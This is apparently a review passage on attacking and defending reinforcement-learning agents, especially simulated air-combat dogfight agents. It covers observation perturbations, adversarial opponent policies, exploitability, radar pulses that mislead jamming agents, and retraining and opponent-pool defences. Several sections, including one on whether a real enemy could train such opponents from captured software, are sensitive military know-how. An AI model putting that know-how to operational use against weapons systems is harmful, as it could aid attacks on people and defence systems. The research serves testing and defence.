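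*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tested one protected agent on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with ε = 0.15. The agent scored 6,719 without errors, 6,552 under random errors and 2,757 under the most damaging of the attacks. A tester who tried only random errors would have reported a loss of 2.5% instead of 59%. The unprotected agent in the same experiment fell from 6,583 to 996 under random errors. It is therefore not surprising that an unprotected dogfight agent loses half its wins to random errors, and a protected one that loses almost none could still be vulnerable to attacks.

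Replacing random errors with a single learned attacker would not be enough to establish robustness either. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They found that the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another. Testing with only a few attackers can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

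The size of the errors is also unclear. The paper divides each observed number by its full range, so that 360 degrees becomes 1, and states that ε is 0.1 for all the rescaled numbers. Taken literally, this allows an error of 36 degrees in each aircraft's heading, and ε = 0.4 allows 144 degrees. In an airspace 5 km wide, ε = 0.1 would allow errors of 500 metres in each aircraft's position along one axis, and of a kilometre in the distance between them, which is nearly the largest starting distance. But the paper also states that the error range for each number depends on its standard deviation. If headings were spread evenly around the circle, their standard deviation would be about 104 degrees, and the limits would be about 10 degrees at ε = 0.1 and 42 degrees at ε = 0.4. This second reading seems more likely, since an agent could hardly win most of its fights with headings wrong by up to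 144 degrees. The paper does not say which reading is right, so readers cannot compare the errors in the test with those of an actual radar.

In a separate run of 1,000 fights at ε = 0.1, the protected agent won 63.01% and took an average of 60 seconds to reach a winning position. Its win rate in the robustness test seems to have been well above 63% at the same ε, since it started at about 80% and stayed roughly stable. With 1,000 fights, chance accounts for only about three percentage points either way.

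Different set-ups may explain the gap. In the 63% run, both sides had the stronger aircraft and the opponent searched to depth 4. In training, only the agent had the stronger aircraft. The description of the robustness test gives neither the aircraft nor the search depth. If the test kept the training arrangement, some of the 80% came from better thrust and faster rolls, and the figure for equal aircraft is nearer 63%. A shallower search by the opponent could have had a similar effect. The two agents can still be compared if both flew under the same conditions, but 80% is not a reliable measure of how good either one is.

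A thousand fights can give a win rate of 63.0% or 63.1%, but not 63.01%. That figure could be an average of the separate win rates from the four starting arrangements, because random selection would not start exactly 250 fights in each.

### Later tests of dogfight agents

Later Chinese tests of this kind also used random errors. In *Autonomous Maneuvering Decision-Making Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Quan and colleagues repeated their test fights with noise, giving each of the 27 observed numbers its own noise level. They also trained a second agent with TD3, which was developed from the method Kong and colleagues used, and flew both agents from the same starting positions with the same noise. The main agent won significantly more often than the TD3 agent with no noise (p = 0.023), low noise (p = 0.039) and high noise (p = 0.020). In one noisy fight, the TD3 agent lost track of the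 opponent after a sharp left turn and crashed by dropping below the minimum altitude.

The researchers credit the main agent's robustness to its training method, Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards varied choices. The results do not establish this, because the main agent was already ahead without noise, losing one fight in 100 while the TD3 agent lost eight. The significance tests compare the two agents at each noise level, but they do not compare how much performance each agent lost as the noise grew, which a claim about robustness requires.

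*Close-range Air Combat Autonomous Maneuver Decision-Making of UAV Based on TD3-Transformer* describes a TD3 agent with a memory, developed by Yang, Li and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at Beihang University. They feed the policy a history of recent observations and actions instead of only the current observation. The abstract reports that the agent resists observation disturbances better than the baseline agents, but gives no figures. Memory also helped the agent in Zhang and colleagues' grid example, so the approach is promising.

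### Can protection make an agent less robust?

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) argues that ordinary training can produce more robust agents than training against worst-case errors. The experiments used agents that play Atari games from screen images. Some had ordinary training, while others were protected either by a training penalty from a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues or by RADIAL, which relies on interval bound propagation. Korkmaz altered the images in ways that need no knowledge of the network, such as changing the brightness, rotating the picture by a degree or two, blurring it or shifting it by a pixel. Over a range of brightness changes, the protected agent's score collapsed while the ordinary agent's hardly changed.

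Korkmaz's explanation is that the protection covers only one kind of change. Worst-case perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas changes in brightness and contrast alter its coarse structure. Training against worst-case perturbations may leave the agent more exposed to changes in brightness and contrast. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that training with certified protection limits how well agents generalise.

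The evidence against protection is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In the direct comparison on two games, most of the changes destroyed the scores of all three agents, but blurring was an exception. In BankHeist, it removed 98% of the ordinary agent's score and 98.5% of the RADIAL agent's, but only 0.3% of the score of the agent with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. In Pong, it removed all of the ordinary agent's score, 90% of the RADIAL agent's and about 80% of the other protected agent's. Korkmaz points out that these settings came from tests on ordinary agents and were not chosen to hurt protected ones. The evidence against protection therefore comes mainly from the experiments that varied the strength of each change.

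Korkmaz also accepts that the protected agents are more robust to errors within the budget ε, and objects only about errors outside it. The objection is relevant to Kong and colleagues' agent, which observes absolute coordinates. If a fault shifted both aircraft 500 metres east in its observation, their relative position would be unchanged, but the agent might behave differently at the new coordinates. Kong and colleagues' tests include no such shared offset. It would be sensible to add these cases to the tests and keep the protection, since dropping it would lose the benefit against small errors without making the agent safe against large ones.

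There is also evidence that training for bad observations helps with failures that are not worst cases. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to cross a maze with zones that blacked out the camera or added strong noise to the laser range-finder. Adversarial training improved the robots' performance where the sensors failed, but generally made it somewhat worse where they worked.

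Protected training does not always lower an agent's performance in normal conditions. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, the protected Ant agent scored slightly higher than the ordinary one even without errors, 6,719 to 6,583. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes another way to limit the loss. The training adjusts the strength of the attack at each state so that the agent can still earn a set share of the difference in reward between normal conditions and the worst case. With an intermediate share, the policies withstood a wide range of error sizes and kept their normal performance. The choice between ordinary and protected training for a dogfight agent should therefore depend on tests with the errors its sensors are likely to make, including some that were not in its training.

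### Misleading a jamming agent

To attack a dogfight agent's observations outside a simulation, someone would have to get false numbers into the aircraft. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, Beijing Institute of Technology, 2026) studies attacks on an agent that decides how to jam an enemy radar. This agent's observations come largely from the radar itself, because a jammer chooses its interference to suit the pulses it receives. The radar can therefore influence the jammer's choices by changing its pulses, without any access to the jammer's software.

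To attack the jammer, the researchers first train a substitute agent to imitate it from recorded examples of its behaviour, because they assume no prior knowledge of its network. They then use the substitute's gradients to search for pulse settings that would mislead the jammer. The search takes large steps at first and smaller ones later. After every step, it returns any out-of-range setting to its permitted range so that the radar can transmit the pulses.

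The altered pulses disrupted the jamming agents and improved the radar's ability to detect targets under jamming, though the abstract gives no figures for the improvement. The abstract describes the attack as black-box, but the training aligns the substitute's parameters with the victim's. If this requires the jammer's actual parameters, the attacker has more access than "black-box" usually implies.

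The study adds a physical way to alter the victim's observations, through the pulses a radar sends. The attack is limited to pulses the radar is allowed to send, which is a more meaningful limit than Kong and colleagues' ε, a number applied to rescaled data. The set-up also differs from the state-adversarial model, in which a false observation leaves the real situation unchanged. Here, changing the pulses also changes how well the radar can detect targets, so a pulse that fools the jammer could still be a bad choice. Measuring detection under jamming accounts for both effects, while counting the jammer's mistakes would not.

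The roles are also reversed, since the radar uses the attack to defend itself against the jammer. Such work is a reason to test jamming agents against radars that adapt their pulses, as well as the radars in their training data.

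## Opponents trained to beat a fixed agent

An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy trained specifically to make one fixed victim lose. The opponent can mislead the victim through the way it moves, while everything the victim observes remains true. The radar in the jamming study similarly misled its victim with real pulses, without touching the victim's software.

To train one, a tester freezes the victim's policy and puts the victim in a simulator with a new agent. As with Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary from 2021, the frozen victim is then part of the environment, but the new agent's actions are moves in the game instead of errors in the victim's observations. If the new agent takes action a and the victim takes action b, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

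p′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

where π is the victim's policy. The new agent's reward is the victim's loss, often just a positive number for winning and a negative one for anything else. The tester never has to calculate the sum, because the simulator samples from it whenever the victim acts, and needs no access to the victim's network.

An opponent trained to beat a fixed agent need not be a good player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes one that lost to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, with KataGo searching deeply enough to outplay any human.

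### The first adversarial policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using games between simulated robots. The published policies they attacked had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

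To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

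The method was less successful in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The method did even worse with four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of what it observes. A victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and 15 for a four-legged opponent's. Kong and colleagues' dogfight agent observes only seven numbers about its opponent, so it may be harder to confuse this way, but a comparison of two games with very different bodies is weak evidence for that.

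Gleave and colleagues' adversary maximises its own reward, which hurts the victim only if one side's gain is the other's loss. Many games also have rewards that don't work this way. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, an adversary may earn rewards for gathering resources without harming the victim. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore trained their adversary to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's, in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021). It won 98% of its StarCraft II games against the victim, compared with 31% for the earlier method. However, the new method requires the attacker to know the victim's reward at each step.

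Their adversary also found a loophole in four-legged sumo. A game counted as a draw if a robot fell before the two had touched, so the adversary threw itself to the ground. It won or drew about 88% of games this way, and blinding the victim made almost no difference. The fault lay in the rules, not the victim. Testers therefore have to look at how an adversary wins as well as how often, particularly in a simulator with its own rules for draws and time limits.

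### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could take from a policy. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

e(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

where u(π, σ) is the average score of π against an opponent σ, and v is the value of the game, the average score that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0.

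Suppose a victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The table shows what each of its moves contributes to its average score against three simple opponents.

| Opponent always plays | From rock | From paper | From scissors | Victim's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

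Averaged over the three opponents, the victim scores 0, the same as a perfect player. But an opponent that always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 points a game against it. No opponent can do better, because a mixture of moves scores an average of the rows of the table, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. The opponent that always plays paper is itself a very poor player, with an exploitability of 1, because always playing scissors beats it every time.

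Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent in a game as large as a dogfight. As Gleave and colleagues point out, training an adversary gives a lower limit on the victim's exploitability, because the best opponent must do at least as well. If both sides fly the same aircraft from equivalent starting positions, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the value of the fight is 0. An adversary that won 60 fights in 100, lost 30 and drew 10 would then show that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.3. In the runner's game the two sides have different tasks and the value is unknown, so the adversary's 86% shows only that the runner and its normal opponent were not playing perfectly against each other.

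### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Self-play can fail to remove such weaknesses, even though a copy of the agent could exploit any flaw and force the agent to correct it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that each new version of an agent learns the best reply to the version before it. The best reply to the victim in the table is always to play paper. The next version always plays scissors, the one after that always plays rock, and then the cycle repeats. Each new version beats its predecessor but has an exploitability of 1, four times the victim's.

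Training against a mixture of all past versions solves this in a small game, where the average of the agent's moves approaches one third each. This is guaranteed only with very long training and exact best replies. A neural network that trains for a limited time on a complicated game has neither, and *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the basic reason why adversarial policies exist.

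Self-play also produces a narrow range of situations. The runner's training partners tried to block it, so it had little practice against an opponent lying on the floor. Gleave and colleagues found that activity in the victim's network was very different against the adversary than against a normal opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo's type of neural network was at fault instead. They trained a professional-level Go program that used a different type, a vision transformer, and it lost to the same kind of attack. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

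Some air-combat developers use a pool of varied opponents, as in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026). A pool widens the range of situations the agent faces, but none of the opponents in it is trained solely to beat the finished agent.

### Searching harder for weaknesses

An adversary that receives a reward only at the end of a game may never stumble on the victim's weakness. The early methods explored by adding random noise to the adversary's moves. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, instead pay the adversary a bonus for exploring. Zheng works at City University of Hong Kong, with co-authors at Fudan, Tsinghua, Xi'an Jiaotong and the technology company Tencent. Their adversary maximises

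J = J_win + τ · J_bonus

where J_win measures its success against the victim and τ is the weight of the bonus. They tried four bonuses. One rewards the adversary for spreading its time evenly over many situations, and another for reaching situations that none of its earlier versions reached. A third rewards it for drawing the victim towards a state that is bad for the victim, by default the victim's starting position. The last rewards it for acting differently from its own past versions. To judge how unusual a situation is, the method measures its distance from the most similar ones on record.

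A bonus can distract the adversary from winning, so the method adjusts the weight as training proceeds:

τ = 1 / (1 + λ)

λ starts at 0, so the bonus has full weight at first. After each round, λ rises by a step size η times any fall in the success rate, or drops by η times any gain. If η is 10 and the success rate falls by five percentage points in the first round, λ rises to 0.5 and τ drops to 0.67.

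In the runner's game, the adversary with the bonus for new situations won 83.91% of the time, compared with 59.64% for Gleave and colleagues' method. In a penalty shoot-out between two humanoid robots, the rates were 56.96% and 47.02%. The adversary in the runner's game learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the floor, so some of the gain there came from better blocking and not from confusing the victim.

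The improvement is smaller than it looks, however. Gleave and colleagues reported 86% in the runner's game for the best of five training runs, which is higher than both of Zheng and colleagues' figures. Results vary a lot between runs, and Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best. Their experiments are better evidence that exploration helps a typical run than that it finds new weaknesses.

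The bonus has one part for situations new to the adversary and another for situations new to the victim. When the researchers gave all the weight to the adversary's part, the win rate fell back to about 60%. The paper attributes the success to the adversary's part, but its formula and this result suggest that the success comes from pushing the victim into unfamiliar situations.

The same bonuses also improve attacks with false observations. Attacks using them did more damage than Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method against 15 of 22 simulated robots. Zheng and colleagues report a drop of 34% to 54% for specially protected agents, but they measured it in these experiments, not against trained opponents.

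### Opponents that see only part of the game

An adversary in these games sees everything that happens, and in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it even receives the victim's own observations. A fighter or ground unit would have much less information. Ma and colleagues, led from Zhejiang University, studied opponents that see only part of the game. Some of the co-authors work at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment and at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons.

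In the main game, the victim controls two or three predators on a flat map and the attacker controls one to four prey. The predators are slower than the prey and have to cooperate to catch them. Ma and colleagues hid predators from the prey at random, beyond a certain distance, or, in a second game, inside a forest.

The SUB-PLAY method trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey might see. With three predators, it trains four policies, for zero, one, two and three visible predators. At every step, each prey counts the predators it can see and uses the matching policy.

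The difficulty is that some of these situations are rare. In one setting, the prey saw no predators in 4% of steps, one in 8%, two in 24% and three in 65%, so the first two policies would have had little to learn from. SUB-PLAY therefore shares experience between the policies. If a situation is uncommon, the probability that its policy also receives a step recorded in another situation is

P = (0.5 − f + σ)^(d/√n)

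Here f is how often the receiving policy's own situation occurs, σ is the standard deviation of these frequencies, d is the difference in the number of visible predators, and n is the number of policies. A policy receives more steps from situations similar to its own, and more if its own situation is rare. In the setting above, the policy for no visible predators receives roughly 85% of the steps with one visible predator and 60% of those with three.

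With a quarter of the predators hidden at random, three predators caught two prey in 90% of games when the prey followed a simple rule, 78% when they used an ordinary adversarial policy, and 58% when they used SUB-PLAY. Overall, SUB-PLAY cut the predators' performance, a combination of catches and collisions, to 52% of its normal level when predators were hidden at random, 56% with limited range, and 59% with the forest.

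The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators. The prey had learned to use their higher speed to race to the edge of the map and stay there, a sensible and straightforward way to avoid a slower pursuer. But they were not better players in general. Against predators that followed a simple rule, SUB-PLAY's prey were caught in 31% of games, compared with 26% for the rule-based prey.

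### Attacks by a neutral party

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering describe an attacker that does not compete with the victim. It controls units that belong to neither side and affect the victim only through their shared environment.

A neutral unit has no score of its own to maximise, and the victim's rewards are private. Peng and colleagues therefore list the ways in which the victim's task can fail, mainly damage and delay, and reward the neutral units for causing them. Calculating that reward at every step would require a view of the whole game. Instead, a network with a memory, called an LSTM, estimates it from what the neutral units can see. Its training error is

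L = (R − Σₜ mₜ)²

where mₜ is the estimated reward at step t and R is a score that depends only on whether the victim completed its task. The network thus learns to divide a single result at the end of the game among the steps that led to it. On a StarCraft II map with eight soldiers on each side and two neutral units, training took 2 million games, compared with 18 million for a more traditional reward.

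The table gives the victims' win rates, which in the two driving tasks measure how often the victim's cars succeeded.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier a side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers a side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, ten mixed units a side | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
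| Driving through a junction | 72% | 28% |

The paper's claim that the attack cuts win rates to 10% or less everywhere holds for the StarCraft II maps but not for the driving tasks. The attack is also compared only with no attack, not with neutral units that move at random, so some of the loss in performance could come simply from having extra units in the way. Gleave and colleagues' random and motionless opponents would be a useful control.

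### Retraining against the adversary

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against its normal opponent. When it trained against both, it kept most of that skill, though the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

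Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying flat on the ground to trip the runner. The researchers see some progress in this, since the new adversaries had to interfere physically instead of merely confusing the runner.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a new adversary can beat a retrained victim. If the victim in the table practises only against an opponent that always plays paper, it learns to always play scissors. A new adversary can then beat it every time by playing rock, so its exploitability rises from 0.25 to 1. Retraining against one opponent corrects only the victim's response to that opponent, so the victim must also train against the other possible replies to get closer to perfect play.

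The strength of the adversary used in retraining also matters. Guo and colleagues retrained one StarCraft II victim agent against their own adversary and another against a weaker one produced by Gleave and colleagues' method. The first won or drew 89% of its games against the stronger adversary and 99% against the weaker one. The second won or drew 87% against the weaker adversary but only 4% against the stronger one. A developer who retrains and tests an agent against the same weak adversary could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent is robust.

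Repeating the process many times gives only limited protection against new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. They then trained a new adversary, using less than 5% as much computing as the defended program had needed, and it won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The new adversary used another variant of the same basic attack, which involves a ring-shaped group of stones. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training against one did not reliably help it against the next. Letting KataGo search more made the attack less effective and increased the computing needed to train it.

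The Chinese studies found similar limits. Ma and colleagues' attack still worked after five rounds of retraining. Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft II victim, which raised its win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%, so the retraining helps overall only if attacks are very common. They also tested PATROL, a defence that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed to bring a victim closer to perfect play in two-player games. With PATROL, the victim won 82% of games under attack when each side had one soldier. After the attackers changed the density of neutral units and retrained, the victim won 38%.

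Another option is to change policies between games so that an attacker cannot adapt to a single one. Ma and colleagues found that this made almost no difference if the attacker had trained against every policy in the set. When the attacker had access to only a third of them, the attack was usually weaker, by up to 43%, but in a few settings it was stronger. Keeping some policies secret and replacing them regularly therefore seems more useful than just having several.

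### Could a real enemy train such an opponent?

Training an adversary takes many games. Gleave and colleagues trained theirs for 20 million steps, which is at least 40,000 attempts to stop the runner, since each attempt lasts at most 500 steps. Training the neutral units took millions of games. No air force could arrange that many fights against an enemy's aircraft, and an aircraft lost in a real fight can't be used again. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes repeated games against the victim.

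An enemy that captured the system or stole its software could run the agent in a simulator as often as it liked. The same policy would probably still be in service, because developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a policy after testing it, and Ma and colleagues expect months or even years between updates. Every aircraft using that policy would share any weakness the enemy found. The enemy would still need a simulator accurate enough for an attack developed there to work in a real fight, and none of the studies above has shown this for air combat.

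An enemy might also train against a similar agent and hope that the result carries over. The Go adversary beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could win by copying its strategy. A pilot might likewise be able to exploit a known weakness without trained software. But transfer does not always work. Ma and colleagues' prey gained no advantage in avoiding capture by rule-based predators, and the kneeling sumo wrestler was much less effective against some victims than others, although each victim faced a separate adversary. Guo and colleagues found some transfer between victims that differed only in their training settings and starting points, and more when the adversary exploited the rules of the game. Transfer is therefore most plausible between agents that share a training method and a simulator, and an enemy would have to guess both.

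An enemy could realistically practise through repeated encounters against only some systems. Ma and colleagues' adversaries needed about 20,000 steps, or some 800 short games, while the victims needed about 700,000. Small drones that fight every day might give an enemy that many encounters, but fighters that it rarely meets would not. Ma and colleagues also propose learning from recordings of past games, which would let an enemy reuse each encounter many times.

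A developer testing its own agent faces none of these obstacles, so it can use an adversarial policy as a test even if no enemy could train one. The test can make the agent look more vulnerable than it would be against an enemy with less access, or less vulnerable than it would be against a better-trained opponent.

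## Air combat agents against unfamiliar opponents

Chinese air-combat researchers often call an agent robust when it beats opponents it did not meet in training. To test this, they fly the agent against several existing opponents and average the results. This does not measure resistance to an adversarial policy, because none of the opponents are adapted to the agent. Kong and colleagues' test with deeper-searching opponents was a narrow case, since only the opponents' skill changed.

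Let u(π, σ) again be the average score of a policy π against an opponent σ. If the tester's pool contains the opponents σ₁ to σₙ, then

min over all σ of u(π, σ) ≤ min over the pool of u(π, σᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ u(π, σᵢ)

The term on the left determines the agent's exploitability, and the term on the right is the pool average that most papers report. An agent with a good average can therefore still do badly against some opponent, as the uneven rock-paper-scissors player in the previous section does.

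### One opponent in eight versions

Han, Cheng and Lv (2024) ran a small test of this kind in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*. Their agent flies a simulated F-16. Once a second it picks one of eight standard manoeuvres, such as a climb, a loop or a turn towards the opponent, and a conventional flight controller carries it out. An aircraft does damage while its nose points within one degree of a target between 100 metres and one kilometre away. One second of damage destroys the target.

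The agent trained against an opponent controlled by a decision tree, a fixed list of if-then rules. By default the opponent chases the agent, and it has three optional sets of rules. The self-protection rules make it climb whenever it drops below 1,000 metres and fly straight whenever it slows below Mach 0.3. The escape rules make it loop upwards or dive away when the agent gets behind it at close range. The yo-yo rules make it trade height for speed, or speed for height, as it approaches from a distance.

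All three sets were on during training. For the test, the researchers switched them on and off in every combination, which gave eight versions of the opponent, and flew 400 fights from random starting positions against each. One of the eight was the training opponent, so only seven were unfamiliar. The fights missing from the table were draws.

| Opponent's optional rules | Agent won | Agent lost |
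|---|---|---|
| None | 54.00% | 30.50% |
| Yo-yo | 53.00% | 31.50% |
| Escape | 56.50% | 30.50% |
| Escape and yo-yo | 55.75% | 31.25% |
| Self-protection | 70.75% | 15.25% |
| Self-protection and yo-yo | 70.00% | 15.25% |
| Self-protection and escape | 85.50% | 9.50% |
| All three (training opponent) | 85.75% | 9.25% |

With 400 fights, chance could shift the win rate by about five percentage points either way, so it does not explain the drop from 86% to 53%. The yo-yo rules made almost no difference because they apply only beyond three kilometres, and the aircraft were rarely that far apart. Self-protection mattered most, with the agent winning an average of 78% of its fights against the four opponent versions that had it and 55% against the four that did not. This is surprising because an opponent that takes no care to avoid the ground should be a worse pilot.

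### The altitude rule

The agent seems to have learned to use the opponent's self-protection rules against it. Han and colleagues describe one fight in which both aircraft started at 5,000 metres. For nearly two minutes the agent chose one descending manoeuvre after another, and the opponent followed it down. When the opponent dropped below 1,000 metres, its altitude rule made it climb, and the agent turned in behind it. The opponent looped to escape, but the agent looped at the same moment, stayed behind it and won after 169 seconds. The researchers call this tactic "Dive and Chase".

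With the altitude rule switched off, the dive no longer forces the opponent to climb. The table doesn't show whether this rule alone explains the drop, because the self-protection switch also controls the low-speed rule. But the fight is good evidence that the altitude rule contributes.

Forcing an enemy down towards the ground is a reasonable tactic because every pilot has to pull up eventually, but the agent relies on the opponent always pulling up at the same height and in the same way. A pilot who noticed this could turn while climbing or refuse to follow the agent down.

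This agent is in effect an adversarial policy with the decision tree as its victim, and some of what it learned works only on that opponent. It was still a competent player in general and won more fights than it lost against all eight versions, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs.

The results probably overstate what the method usually achieves, because Han and colleagues chose their best agent for the eight-version test. They had trained ten agents from different random starts, and in 100 test fights some won 90% and others only 80%.

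### Building a pool of opponents

The obvious remedy is to train the agent against many opponents. Air-combat researchers' methods for doing this differ mainly in where the opponents come from and how often the agent meets each one.

*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a basic form of self-play called fictitious self-play. The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, began with a pool containing a single opponent that flew straight and level. Each new agent trained against opponents drawn at random from the pool until its reward stopped rising. The researchers then froze it, added it to the pool and trained the next agent from scratch against the enlarged pool.

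Keeping old versions in the training pool prevents the agent from forgetting how to beat them, which can happen when it trains only against its latest copy. In 64 fights against each opponent, the third generation beat the second 84% of the time, the first 78% and the straight-and-level opponent 94%. The second generation had done better against the first, beating it 88% of the time. Chai and colleagues explain that an agent training against a whole pool may give up some wins against one member to do better overall. But the difference is only six fights in 64, so it could also be chance.

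Drawing opponents with equal probability wastes many fights on ones the agent already beats. Prioritised sampling picks opponents according to past results instead. In Feng and colleagues' competition agent, the probability of meeting opponent B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), with f(x) = e⁻ˣ

where x_B is the agent's current win rate against B and the sum runs over all opponents C in the pool. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, used f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which concentrates harder on difficult opponents as p rises. Under AlphaStar's rule, an opponent that the agent always beats drops out of training altogether. Feng and colleagues preferred their own rule because it keeps such opponents in occasional use, so the agent does not forget how to beat them.

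The rule favors harder opponents only slightly. An opponent that always wins gets e (about 2.7) times as many training fights as one that always loses. At the agent's final win rates, the hardest of its 12 opponents would get about 14% of the fights, and the six that it beat every time would together get 39%. AlphaStar's rule with p = 2 would give the hardest opponent 43% and those six none.

### Populations and evolving pools

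In population play, several agents learn at the same time and serve as one another's opponents. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Combat Vehicles*, sample opponents that have won often in the past, whereas Feng and colleagues favour opponents that beat the current agent. A generally strong opponent may not expose a particular agent's weakness.

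Agents that train together tend to become alike, and a population of near-copies is no better than self-play. The 2025 method therefore rewards agents for population entropy, a measure of how varied the group's choices are. Population entropy is higher when half the agents turn left and half turn right in the same situation than when they all turn left.

This reward can encourage bad moves, because turning right may be a mistake. One primary agent is therefore trained only to win, without regard to population entropy, while its partners provide the variety. The abstract reports that this training made agents much more robust than other methods did, but gives no win rates.

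*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes a pool for two-against-two missile combat that changes during training. It starts with a rule-based expert. Every 20 episodes the current policy fights that expert, and if it wins more than half the time, a copy of it joins the pool. Each opponent has a difficulty D, which is its own win rate against the rule-based expert. The probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to

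exp(−(D − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the difficulty the agent should be facing now and σ sets how far the choice may stray from it. With σ at 0.1, for instance, an opponent 0.2 above or below μ would appear about a seventh as often as one exactly at μ. Whenever the agent passes its test against the expert, μ rises by 0.01, up to a limit of 0.8. The pool holds at most 50 opponents. When it is full, the program discards those whose difficulty is farthest from the agent's own level.

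This gives the agent opponents it can learn from, neither too weak nor too strong. The weak point is the measure of difficulty, which depends on a single rule-based opponent. A policy that had found a trick like the dive below 1,000 metres would get a high D, although any agent that did not fall for the trick might beat it easily.

Lv and colleagues use a method they call opponent learning for single combat beyond visual range. The agent first spends 200 rounds learning to copy a scripted expert's moves. It then plays 500 rounds against a frozen copy of itself, which the program updates at intervals. Every 50 rounds, the program also mixes in stored experience to stop the agent adapting too closely to one opponent. Copying gives the agent sensible moves from the start, and self-play lets it improve on the expert. *Advancing Autonomous BVR Air Combat* (Wang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) also guides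 learning with demonstrations, combined with the reuse of earlier strategies.

### The competition agent and its twelve opponents

Feng and colleagues' result is the most informative of these, because other teams built the opponents. Some of those teams used written rules and others machine learning. In the simulated contest, each side has one crewed aircraft and four drones, and can see everything. A side loses at once if its crewed aircraft is destroyed.

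The agent's win rate averaged 78% against the 12 teams. It beat six teams every time and a seventh in 95% of fights. Its win rates against the other five were 67%, 60%, 53%, 41% and 21%.

An agent that Feng and colleagues built from expert rules had an average win rate of 62%, but it did better than the learning agent against four teams. It won every fight against one of them, which the learning agent beat 67% of the time. The researchers also compared results between the teams and found that some styles counter others. They suggest that there may be no strategy that does well against every opponent.

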